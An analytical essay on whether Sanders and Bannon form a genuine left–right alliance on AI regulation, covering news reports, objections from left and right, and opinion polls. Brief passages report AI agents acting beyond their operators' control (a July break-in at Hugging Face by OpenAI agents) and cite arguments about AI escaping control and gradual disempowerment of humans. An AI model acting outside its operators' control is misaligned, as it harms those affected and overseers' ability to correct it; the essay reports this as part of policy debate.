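Appearing at the same event is weak evidence of an alliance, because the organiser chooses the speakers and opponents often accept the same invitation. A shared complaint is stronger evidence, but two camps that object to the same thing may disagree about the remedy and never work together. In an alliance, they agree on an aim and act together to achieve it, for example through a joint bill, campaign or vote. It is still an alliance if it covers only one issue or fails.

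Sanders has formed left–right alliances before. In 2018 he and the Republican senator Mike Lee led a resolution to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen, and the Senate passed it that December. In February 2025 he and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cap credit card interest at 10%. He disagrees with both men about most other things, so a left–right alliance on AI would not have to reconcile socialism with nationalism. It should, however, leave some record of joint work, such as a bill sponsored by both sides.

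### NPR's two versions

NPR member stations carried two versions of its story about the assembly. KCLU in California ran the first, a 546-word preview by Maham Javaid. WCBE in Columbus, Ohio, ran the revised version, which is 836 words long and adds Huo Jingnan as a second reporter.

In the first version, NPR reported that the poles of American politics were coming together and that Sanders and Bannon "have joined forces" to push for more human control over AI. The evidence was that both men appeared on the programme, alongside actors, religious leaders and bereaved parents; NPR cited nothing the two had done together. Javaid added that politicians in both parties were responding to voters' worries, and that the House was about to vote on a bill to protect households from the energy costs of data centres.

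Javaid also wrote that both men would appear in order to convince Congress to work faster. That was true of Sanders, but Shepard and Birnbaum reported that Bannon preferred executive action by Trump and told the audience that legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while".

NPR later changed its headline from saying the two would "share a stage" to saying they "call for curbs on AI". The revised summary by Javaid and Huo no longer describes the political poles as coming together, and it ends with the caveat that "their policy proposals are far apart". It still presents the pairing as a sign that political alliances are being upended, but now attributes this to "worries over rapidly advancing AI" rather than to AI itself.

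The summary's evidence for upended alliances is that Sanders and Bannon both appeared at the assembly. The warning about policy has better support, because their speeches contradicted each other on China and on who should act.

### Axios and the "scrambled" alliances

Axios made a similar claim more cautiously. In the preview, Curi described Sanders, Bannon and the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon as unlikely allies and said their appearance was a sign of AI "upending political norms". Curi concluded that AI was creating unusual alliances, but that "whether they translate into public policy is far from settled". After the speeches, Curi wrote that alarm over AI was "scrambling traditional political alliances", but that the event had also shown the limits of the convergence. Speakers largely agreed that the country needed stronger safeguards, but not on what those should be.

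"Scrambling" is easier to defend than "joined forces", because old alliances can weaken without new ones replacing them. There is good evidence that alliances on the right are weakening. In May, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon and Amy Kremer, wrote to the president asking him to test and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Curi reported that the letter put a vocal part of Trump's base at odds with the White House, where the prevailing view was that America would win the AI race by regulating lightly and overriding most state AI laws.

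The left is also divided. Axios reported that in April Sanders broke with the view, common in both parties, that AI development is a race against China. In September he proposed a ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as siding with the "doomers", critics of the industry who fear that very advanced AI could cause a literal apocalypse. Other critics consider such talk advertising for the companies and want to focus on the harm AI does on a human scale.

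These reports support the claim that AI divides each party internally, but they do not show that the dissenters in the two parties have united. A Republican who rejects Trump's AI policy may still be unwilling to work with Sanders.

The same September article said that Sanders and Bannon had already found common cause over data centres. Sanders's bill on data centres also came from the left alone. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, another progressive, introduced it in March to ban their construction until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. The technology newsletter Understanding AI predicted in its article on the bill, *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, that a broad coalition of AI sceptics would be hard to assemble.

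Two politicians can propose the same remedy without becoming allies. In June, Trump said the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after Sanders had made a similar case. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that the "strangest political convergence of 2026" had become stranger. Sanders was then closer to Trump on public ownership than he later proved to be to Bannon on most issues at the assembly. But by September, Sanders was calling Trump's ignorance of AI embarrassing.

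### Where the two men agree and differ

Sanders and Bannon share a fairly detailed complaint about AI. Barrett reported that both men think that AI is dangerous if left unchecked and that Washington is moving too slowly to rein it in. Both call the owners of AI companies oligarchs. In a statement to Curi before the event, Bannon said the oligarchs had "lied from the beginning" about the dangers of racing ahead without guardrails.

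Their fears overlap too. In his *Wall Street Journal* essay *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders warned that AI threatens jobs, equality, human connection, democracy and perhaps human survival. Bannon told Blaze Media that AI was "the central issue of our time" and the most important development in the history of *Homo sapiens*. He dismissed feuds over right-wing media figures such as Tucker Carlson as noise from a "high school cafeteria". According to Straight Arrow's August article *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*, he had also been warning people around Trump that AI could lead to job losses.

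The Sanders–Casar bill came out on 23 September, eight days after the assembly. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The table compares Sanders's and Bannon's positions.

| | Sanders | Bannon | Source |
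|---|---|---|---|
| What he fears | Lost jobs, inequality, isolation, damage to democracy, and AI that escapes human control | Lost jobs, catastrophic harm, and a change in the future of the human species | Sanders; Blaze Media; Straight Arrow |
| Whom he blames | A handful of very rich people, Congress under both parties, and Trump | Chief executives who want the public to carry the risk, and their influence in the White House | Shepard and Birnbaum; Straight Arrow |
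| Remedy | A ban on superintelligence, and a pause on the most advanced AI until federal rules exist | Mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models | Cappelletti; Straight Arrow |
| Who should act | Congress | Trump, by executive action | Shepard and Birnbaum |
| China | A treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI | No American chips or technology for China | Curi |
| Trump | Finds his ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing" | Has "a quite different opinion" of him from Sanders's | Shepard and Birnbaum |

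Sanders and Bannon support fairly similar rules. Bannon wants the government to approve powerful models before companies release them, and the Sanders–Casar bill would require federal approval before companies could deploy advanced systems. Bannon also signed the March declaration, which calls for a ban on superintelligence. The bill would make such a ban permanent, unlike the declaration, but staff could negotiate that difference. If only the content of the rules mattered, the two camps could probably draft a bill on pre-release approval together.

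They disagree more seriously about who should have power over the companies. According to Straight Arrow, Casar wanted to limit concentrated power by law and fund regulators to enforce the limits, while Bannon wanted a president to use concentrated power directly against the technology industry. An executive order is quick, but the next president can revoke it. A president who can approve or reject AI models at will could also reward friendly companies and punish critical ones.

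The bill would not remove that danger entirely, because presidents nominate the heads of federal departments. But Congress would set the standards, and a company or a member of the public could ask a court to enforce them. Progressives who fear Trump are unlikely to give up that protection for speed. Bannon's supporters may be reluctant to create a large new department that Democrats could one day run.

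#### Trump

Bannon's strategy also depends on staying close to Trump. The president had already ruled out new federal limits on AI, so executive action required changing his mind. Bannon blames the people around Trump rather than Trump himself. In 2025 remarks to *The New York Times*, quoted by Straight Arrow, he compared the technology "broligarchs" at Trump's inauguration to the defeated Japanese on the deck of the battleship *Missouri*, with Trump as the general accepting their surrender. But Bannon said the broligarchs had not really surrendered and were now "inside the wire".

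Sanders and Bannon both complain about oligarchs, but they describe the government differently because Sanders holds Trump himself responsible. If they ran a campaign together, they would have to decide whether to criticise the president. Sanders's supporters would find silence about Trump hard to accept, but if the campaign criticised him, Bannon would lose influence with the one person he thinks can act quickly.

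#### China

Sanders wants a treaty with China, while Bannon wants to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. Curi reported that Bannon told the assembly there should be "no chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology".

A government could do both. During the Cold War, the United States signed arms-control treaties with the Soviet Union while it and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Bannon's quarantine might even help Sanders answer critics such as Speaker Mike Johnson, whose objection to a moratorium would be somewhat weaker if China could not get the chips it needs to catch up.

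An alliance would require both men to give something up. China would want something in return for a pause, and access to American chips is one of the more valuable things the United States could offer, but Bannon rules that out. He also puts the quarantine ahead of rules for American companies. Smuggling is hard to stop, so if the rules had to wait until the quarantine was complete, they might be delayed for years, and Sanders wants those companies to stop now.

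### The groups behind the speakers

The two camps' closest cooperation began months before the assembly and mostly involved people less famous than Sanders and Bannon. In early January, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott in New Orleans. According to The Verge Today, the conference was so secret that guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressives who had drafted Sanders to run for president, and prominent Trump supporters. The Future of Life Institute published the resulting declaration in March.

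Feedbagel's *Secret AI Conference Unites Diverse Political Leaders in New Orleans*, an automated news summary, lists Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the signatories. If the list is right, an organisation from Sanders's wing of the Democratic Party has endorsed the same principles as Bannon.

Signing the declaration gives Sanders and Bannon a common aim, which is one part of an alliance. But signing requires little of them, and the declaration leaves almost all of their disagreements unresolved.

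The day after the assembly, Crilly (2026) asked three people from the two camps for their reactions in the *Washington Examiner* article *What did a progressive and a MAGA warrior make of Bernie*. They were Alan Minsky, the executive director of Progressive Democrats of America, and two Trump supporters, Kremer and the Republican fundraiser Caroline Wren. An alternative headline called the event a "love-in", a strange name for two consecutive speeches in which one speaker insulted the president and the other defended him. The interviewees were well chosen, because Minsky and Kremer lead organisations with their own members, and a lasting alliance would need groups like theirs more than another joint appearance by Sanders and Bannon.

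Some participants also wanted their own party to claim the issue. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Curi she hoped Democratic politicians would promise to make safety as important as innovation, and thought this could turn the election in their favor. She also cited an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft on pupils' data as an example of the solutions emerging while Congress did nothing. Many of the populists at the assembly would probably rather break the power of a company like Microsoft than bargain with it.

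Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, hoped that both parties would see AI as a central issue. She did not want parents to accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety. Single-issue campaigners like her can work with anyone who supports their demand, but they have less reason to support the rest of a coalition's programme.

Casar was more openly partisan. He told *Politico* that he smelled "blood in the water", meaning that public anger at corporate price gouging gave Democrats an opening. He also proposed abolishing super PACs and banning companies from using personal data to set individual prices or wages. In Straight Arrow's account, he was betting that Democrats could win by running against AI companies, and Bannon that Republicans could do so through the president. They were therefore competing for some of the same voters,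 and a joint bill before an election would have let the other party share the credit.

### Joint bills, letters and campaigns

In the months before the assembly, the two camps mostly campaigned separately. Sanders introduced his data-centre bill with Ocasio-Cortez. Humans First, the conservative group that Kremer leads, organised the May letter to Trump and held a tour of town halls in June. Spitfire News had counted nine town halls when it reported on the tour, including four in Florida in the first week of the month. Joe Allen, an organiser for the group and a former *War Room* correspondent, promoted the tour on Bannon's show.

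Bannon holds no office, so he could not have sponsored the superintelligence bill with Sanders. A Republican member of Congress from Bannon's wing of the party could have, as Hawley did with the credit card bill, but both sponsors were progressives. The new supporters Cappelletti reported came from the AI industry and included a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. An alliance between Sanders and employees of the companies he was attacking is less familiar than one between left and right, but it may be more useful for a bill about technical dangers.

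On the day of the assembly, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their joint AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). This meets the definition of an alliance, since two politicians from opposing parties had agreed on a text and were working to pass it. Hawley is also one of the Republicans closest to economic populism.

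Hawley and Blumenthal published a joint framework for AI law in September 2023, three years before Sanders and Bannon spoke at the Marriott Marquis, so the assembly cannot explain their partnership. Blumenthal, who also spoke there, is a fairly conventional Democrat and a former state attorney general with a long record of going after companies on behalf of consumers. His work with Hawley shows that a populist Republican and a Democrat can write an AI bill together, but it is weaker evidence that the socialist left and Trump's base can.

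The two camps ended up on the same side of one important vote. In 2025 the Republican senator Ted Cruz tried to stop states from regulating AI. Bannon campaigned against the plan, and the Senate voted 99–1 to strip it from a larger bill. Sanders, Hawley and Marsha Blackburn all voted to remove it, but so did Cruz once he had lost, and a nearly unanimous vote is little evidence of a special bond between the populist wings. Blocking a bill is also easier than writing one, because a progressive who wants strong consumer protection and a conservative who wants states' rights can both oppose it without agreeing on what should happen next.

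State politics may offer the two camps their best chance to cooperate further. The new Pro-Human AI Coalition plans to concentrate on state legislatures. A state cannot sign a treaty with Xi or decide which chips American companies export, so the argument over China matters much less there. A state bill also doesn't need Trump's signature, so his supporters and opponents could campaign for it without first agreeing about him.

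Congress could still override state AI laws. Cruz has not given up on that, and he told Axios he was "working closely with the White House", Straight Arrow reported in August. A renewed attempt would give progressives and Bannon's supporters the same bill to oppose, as they had in 2025, and this time many of the groups would already have contacts with each other.

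## The case against a left–right alliance on AI

Some critics say a left–right alliance on AI would be wrong because it would strengthen dangerous people or damage the country, while others say it would not work. These objections sometimes conflict, since a coalition too weak to pass a law could hardly make the United States lose its lead over China. But both could be true if an alliance achieved nothing on AI and still made one of its members more respectable.

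### The socialist objection

The harshest critic of the assembly was the World Socialist Web Site, which belongs to a Trotskyist organisation hostile to both American parties. The day after the event, Joseph Kishore accused Sanders and the union leaders of "politically legitimizing the fascist right". Together with older articles on the site, his case runs roughly as follows:

1. Fascists protect capitalism by isolating workers from one another and destroying their organisations, an idea that the World Socialist Web Site (2018) takes from Leon Trotsky.
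2. Bannon and Amy Kremer are fascists.
3. Anger at Trump and the whole political establishment is growing. Sanders's usual role, the World Socialist Web Site (2025) argued in August of that year, is to attract such anger and lead it back into the Democratic Party.
4. By speaking from the same platform as Bannon, Sanders and the union leaders present the far right as a respectable partner.
5. Workers who believe them will be less able to resist Trump and easier to lead in a nationalist direction.

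A reader can reject the word "fascist" and still accept much of this argument. Bannon told *The Economist* that the White House had "a plan" to keep Trump in power for a third term, which the Constitution forbids (World Socialist Web Site, November 2025). Unions have good reason to fear people who would set the Constitution aside. Kishore also points out that Senator Marsha Blackburn, another speaker, has pledged to deport immigrants "whether it takes planes, trains or starships". Immigrant union members may find it odd that their leaders share a "pro-human" platform with her.

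Kishore has less evidence that the event made Bannon more respectable to workers. He notes that Max Tegmark introduced Sanders as a man with "the courage to speak truth to power" and described Bannon in nearly identical language. This praise does not show that any worker now thinks better of Bannon. Kishore also says that demobilising the opposition to Trump was the aim, a much stronger claim than that it was the effect. Sanders, however, spent part of his speech attacking Trump.

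Kishore's follow-up for the World Socialist Web Site, *Silence of the lambs* (2026), describes the coalition as "united on a program of national-security control over technology and hostility to China". This is wrong about Sanders, who asked at the assembly for a treaty with Xi Jinping. Kishore's criticism of other socialists is stronger. *Jacobin* published three articles on AI that week, one of them illustrated with a photograph of Sanders at the assembly, but none about the assembly itself. If its editors thought his appearance with Bannon was justified, they could have explained why.

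He also objects to the host, the Future of Life Institute, which in 2022 offered a $100,000 grant to a foundation created by *Nya Dagbladet*, a Swedish publication known for antisemitic conspiracy theories. The institute later said it had withdrawn the offer after looking into the foundation and had paid nothing, which suggests carelessness more than sympathy.

Sanders came closest to a defence in his speech, when he said that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie", as Curi reported. The best version of this argument is that people with opposed aims often need the same rule. A law against releasing dangerous systems protects a union member no matter who voted for it, and a movement that excludes everyone it finds repugnant may never have the votes to pass one. That is a good reason to accept Josh Hawley's vote in the Senate, but a weaker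 reason to appear with Bannon, who has no vote there.

#### The teachers' union and Microsoft

The World Socialist Web Site separately accuses Randi Weingarten's American Federation of Teachers (AFT) of making a "corporatist pact" with Microsoft. Six days before the assembly, Weingarten and Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, unveiled their agreement on AI in schools. In *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), Renae Cassimeda writes that the agreement bars Microsoft from training AI models on student and teacher data but excludes general-purpose products such as Microsoft 365, Copilot and Teams. Districts get the protections only if they ask for them, and the agreement expires after two years.

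Microsoft signed the agreement with the union's National Academy for AI Instruction. AI companies are funding the academy's five-year budget of $23 million, with $12.5 million from Microsoft, $10 million from OpenAI and $500,000 from Anthropic. Cassimeda says the union did not hold a vote on the agreement or consult its members.

If these details are right, they should worry teachers more than Bannon's presence at the Marriott does. Weingarten has said of the academy's funders that "we went to them, they didn't come to us", and she has continued to criticise the industry despite the funding. On the morning of the assembly, she asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to investigate the industry's rapid, debt-laden expansion, which the AFT (2026) called a threat to its members' retirement security.

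Other unions have similar conflicts. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, reports that some leaders who embrace the technology face resistance from rank-and-file workers. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, writes that many unions see reasons to back the industry. Many unions are not against AI, so Cassimeda's phrase for the assembly, a "red-brown alliance against artificial intelligence", meaning one between socialists and fascists, fits them poorly.

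### What Sanders said about the far right in 2018

In 2018 Bannon was recruiting European nationalists, including Italy's interior minister, Matteo Salvini, for an organisation called The Movement. He also told CNN that he could win over at least 25% of Sanders's followers and form a nationalist governing majority.

That September, Sanders wrote in *The Guardian* about a "new authoritarian axis" of governments hostile to democratic norms, a free press and minorities. He called for "an international progressive movement" to oppose it. Truthout's *Bernie Sanders Calls for a New International Left* presented his essay as an answer to Bannon, though the passages it quotes do not name Bannon.

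Speaking at one event does not contradict the essay. Sanders asked progressives to build a rival movement, and they can do that while occasionally appearing at the same events as their opponents. He was already working with the Republican Mike Lee on Yemen that year. Forming a joint organisation with Bannon's followers, or regularly treating Bannon as a fellow enemy of the oligarchs, would be much harder to reconcile with what he wrote.

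Bannon would benefit from that habit, because his plan for Sanders's followers depends on convincing them that he and Sanders share an enemy. Current Affairs' *Why Right-Wing "Populism" Is A Fraud*, also from 2018, disputes that they do. When an interviewer asked Bannon how he reconciled his attacks on elites with Trump's cabinet of billionaires, he replied that they were "all self-made people", but Betsy DeVos's fortune came from her family. The article concludes that he mostly wanted to replace one set of rich rulers with another.

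The same article sensibly argues for giving Bannon a platform when a persistent interviewer can expose him, but not when the invitation is an honour, such as headlining a festival. The assembly was much closer to the festival, since Bannon gave a speech and no report mentions anyone asking him which billionaires he objected to.

### Botvinick's "hyperauthoritarian spiral"

Matthew Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and Anthropic, is more worried about who might win elections. On 2 December the French journal *Le Grand Continent* published his essay *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He agrees with the assembly's speakers about the danger. AI systems are escaping their designers' control, criminals are preparing to exploit the security flaws that AI uncovers, and federal legislation is urgent. His argument then takes these steps:

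1. Public alarm could help to produce good laws if people made considered demands about the most critical problems.
2. Much of the American debate has instead turned into simple indignation at symbols, such as data centres, or at AI executives personally.
3. The resulting story is that a few corrupt oligarchs have captured the government and are imposing their will on "real Americans". Botvinick thinks this story dominated the midterm campaign, and that Sanders and Bannon told it especially clearly.
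4. The anger could bring to power people who would make AI an instrument of absolute domination.

The warning against attacking AI executives deserves an answer on its merits. Some readers will discount it because the man who gave it works for an AI executive, but he is also asking Congress to regulate his employer.

Anger can lead to domination only if the politicians who benefit from it want to keep AI once they are in office. Bannon fits this condition better than Sanders. He would have a president decide which models companies may release, which would leave the technology intact and put it under one person's influence. Sanders's ban would keep superintelligence from a future strongman, though today's systems are already useful for surveillance.

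AI must also free rulers from the people they now depend on. Dictators need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. The rulers of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen gradually, without anyone plotting to seize power, so the danger could arise under politicians of any kind.

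The last condition, that a less angry politics would be safer, is the most doubtful. In February the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. The company had objected to the use of its AI for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*. The Trump administration wants AI to advance quickly, so officials evidently can try to coerce the industry without being hostile to it.

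Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers the AI industry, had made the best reply a week before the essay appeared. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) argues that genuine democratic control of AI would rule out the Anthropic chief executive's own project of replacing people with machines. Lovely writes that nobody voted for that and nobody would. If he is right, a few people are already gaining enormous power over everyone else, and public anger is one of the few things that might stop them. Botvinick could accept this and still insist that the anger be used to pass laws that bind presidents as well as companies.

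### Whether talk of extinction helps

The left also disagrees about the fear that AI will go rogue and exterminate people, which brought many of the speakers to the assembly. Three days beforehand, Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, told readers to worry instead about the AI companies, which are building systems for mass surveillance, have given the government automatically generated kill lists, and sell products explicitly intended to replace workers. He argued that AI has done these things because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed" it to.

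Merchant thinks extinction talk can even help the companies. He calls it "doom marketing": a product that might end the world must be powerful, so investors, customers and governments will want it. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball agrees that the industry itself has imposed the story. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) connects the story to money. SpaceX has a market value of more than $2 trillion, and a major part of its pitch to investors depends on the claim that the industry is about to create superhuman AI.

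Other sceptics worry more that the fear displaces attention to current harms and realistic policies. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, considers AI's harms widespread and multiplying but says that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Matthew Butterick (2026), a lawyer who helped bring the first copyright suits against generative AI companies, writes in *Big AI to humanity* that science-fiction scenarios are mainly "a vessel for fear" and do not help anyone find realistic policies.

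"Doom marketing" is a plausible explanation for this talk when it comes from a chief executive raising money, but not when it comes from Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic, or from the researchers still employed there and at OpenAI who, Merchant reports, publicly shared his fears. Investors also seemed unimpressed in September, when AI-related shares fell after Amodei promised to slow down. The July break-in at Hugging Face counts against Merchant's view that AI only does what people direct it to do, because OpenAI was responsible for its agents but did not control them.

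Some writers on the left have long treated extinction as part of the case against AI's owners. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reported that Google co-founder Larry Page had called efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction "speciesist", and quoted the AI pioneer Richard Sutton as saying that "we should not resist succession" by machines. Others make arguments that don't depend on how likely extinction is. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* similarly argues against giving private companies such power, whether or not AI kills everyone.

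Merchant thinks the idea is false but may help the movement against big technology companies. Executives issued similar warnings in 2023 with less effect. By 2026 their companies were far richer, and people had seen the data centres and knew more about how the executives behaved, so Coxon's warning reached a public that already distrusted the industry. But people who join the movement because of a fear its own writers do not share may leave when that fear fades.

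This disagreement affects how people on the left judge Bannon. Those who think AI could kill everyone within a few years have reason to accept almost any ally who might help stop it. There is much less to gain from allying with a nationalist who would give the companies' power to the president if your main fear is what companies will do to workers and citizens.

### Objections from the right

Trump and his supporters in Congress object to what Sanders wants, regardless of who joins him. They believe that the country that leads in AI will gain great economic and strategic power, and that China will keep going if the United States stops, so a pause would give away the lead. "We will lose the race," Speaker Mike Johnson said on the day of the assembly. Trump also stressed AI's importance to the American economy, according to Shepard and Birnbaum. Because he considers the existential danger "a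 hoax", he sees little benefit in a pause to outweigh this harm.

This is a strong argument against a pause by the United States alone. Sanders wants a pause that China would join, and nobody can know whether Xi would agree until someone negotiates with him. A treaty would also need a way to catch cheating. The race matters less if no country can control what it is racing to build, so the case for winning it depends heavily on Trump being right about the hoax.

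The argument is also much weaker against the testing and approval that Bannon wants, which would slow American companies far less than a moratorium. Weingarten's letter to Bessent suggests the opposite concern about the economy. If growth depends on an industry that is borrowing heavily, leaving it alone may be unwise.

Free-market writers worry that regulating AI would give the state too much power. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, argues that whoever regulates AI will control the tools that increasingly define modern life, so politicians and bureaucrats will be far more tempted to force their will on private industry. It cites the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example. By this reasoning, a left–right alliance would be especially dangerous because it would win over some of the Republicans who normally resist regulation.

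Other conservatives reject the group's trust in business. Chronicles' *Trump, Anthropic, and What We Should Fear from AI* concedes that companies don't have the same routes to totalitarianism as a state. But it complains that hardly anyone in the dispute has explained why private companies should be allowed to build AI with such capabilities, or why the public should trust them with it.

A free-market writer could answer that customers can leave a bad company more easily than citizens can leave a government. That is true of someone choosing a chatbot, but not of a job applicant rejected by an employer's software. The Anthropic case is also poor evidence against new laws, because the lack of a comprehensive AI statute did not protect the company from the Pentagon. A law with clear standards and a right of appeal might have protected it better.

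### Whether an alliance would achieve anything

Other doubts are practical. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* points out that most Americans are nervous about AI but that this has not become widespread, focused opposition. They use AI for schoolwork, email, shopping and even medical records, and many enjoy the convenience. A coalition that depends on such people might easily win rules on chatbots for children and then lose its supporters when it tried to take away something they used.

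But people can use a product every day and still want the government to restrain its makers. Americans kept driving in the 1960s while Ralph Nader, who has signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, campaigned against the car companies. In 1966 Congress passed a law imposing federal safety standards on new cars.

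## How much of the public opposes AI and its companies

Some commentators claim that most Americans, Republicans and Democrats alike, oppose Big Tech, the largest technology companies. If so, a left–right coalition against AI companies would start with a very large audience. But in most of the polls behind the claim, pollsters ask different questions, such as whether AI is developing too fast, whether it is bad for society, whether the government should regulate it, whether people trust the companies, and whether they would accept a data centre nearby. The same person could love ChatGPT, distrust Sam Altman and oppose a data centre near her home.

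The way pollsters find respondents also matters. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly chosen people and leaves out polls that anyone can join. In one poll of that kind, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. YouGov, whose weekly polls journalists often quote, also uses volunteers, so its figures deserve a little less weight, though it works hard to make its samples representative.

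### Speed

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right.

This result does not depend much on the wording. When Pew asked a similar question in February with a "not sure" option, 16% chose that option and 63% still said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

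The agreement between the parties is weaker. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats said "too fast", against 54% of Republicans. The margin of error for the whole sample is 2.9 percentage points and must be larger for Republicans alone, so they may not have a majority at all. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, wrote that "only about half" of Republicans shared the worry. (This Sanders is Linley, an Associated Press reporter.)

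The gap between the parties may also be growing. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a difference of 5 points. The difference in the AP-NORC poll was 22 points. Some of the increase could come from the pollsters' different methods, but Trump had called the existential fears a hoax ten days before AP-NORC began interviewing, and voters often follow their party's leader on subjects that are new to them.

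### Harm to society

Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and *The Washington Post* from 9 to 13 October. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Among Republicans, 51% called it good and 47% bad, while 63% of Democrats called it bad.

The size of the majority depends heavily on which answers pollsters offer. In October, people had to choose between good and bad. In June, Ipsos had also let them call AI's current impact on society mixed, and most did. *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, from Ipsos, reported that only 35% chose a negative answer and 10% a positive one.

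If nobody changed their mind between June and October, and people treated the two questions as the same, the "mixed" option in the June poll would have removed 22 points from the negative side and 32 from the positive side. A journalist could use the October poll to write that most Americans think AI is bad, or the June poll to write that only about a third do. But critics outnumbered supporters by 3.5 to 1 in June, compared with 1.4 to 1 in October, so the mixed option made their lead look much bigger even though it took away their majority.

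In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It found that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. Roser reports that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned. When Pew first asked in 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. The ratio is now more than five to one.

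However, people can be more concerned than excited about AI without opposing it. In the October poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, as did 57% of Republicans.

Polling on fear of extinction has the same problem. Quinnipiac University asked in September, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. Roser reasonably infers that most Americans believe there is a risk, but they may think it is small. When Ipsos asked in October how high the risk of human extinction was, 33% called it high.

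### Regulation

In February and March, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reported that 65% said too little, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* noted that even among those who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% thought the government had done too little.

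Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86% of respondents were in favour of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were against. People will endorse almost any safeguard that has no drawback for them, so the result is more informative because the question mentioned one. It did not mention falling behind China, the drawback that Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson emphasise, and some Republicans might have answered differently if it had.

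Far fewer people want AI development to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, 30% of respondents said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized its own September poll similarly. Sanders wants to pause the most advanced AI until federal rules exist, a position that a large minority seems to share. The testing Bannon wants is closer to the majority's view.

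Most of Bannon's natural audience seems to be less alarmed about AI than he is. In October, CNBC asked supporters of Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement about a pause in AI development. Nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause, according to results quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Bannon's demand for a ban on superintelligence is, however, narrower than a general pause.

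### The companies and their owners

Quinnipiac's September poll, the best recent measure of trust in the people who run AI companies, found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot.

The 74% is high, but Americans distrust many powerful people. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published a day earlier, found that 67% of registered voters disapproved of the Republicans in Congress and 69% disapproved of the Democrats. The 74% may partly reflect the general anger at a rigged system that Reich describes. Distrust also does not always change what people do. Although most of these voters disapproved of the Democrats in Congress, 51% wanted the party to win the House.

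Only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, which reported on a survey by Gallup and Bentley University. The figure covers businesses that use AI, such as banks with chatbots, as well as AI companies like OpenAI, so it doesn't measure trust in AI companies specifically.

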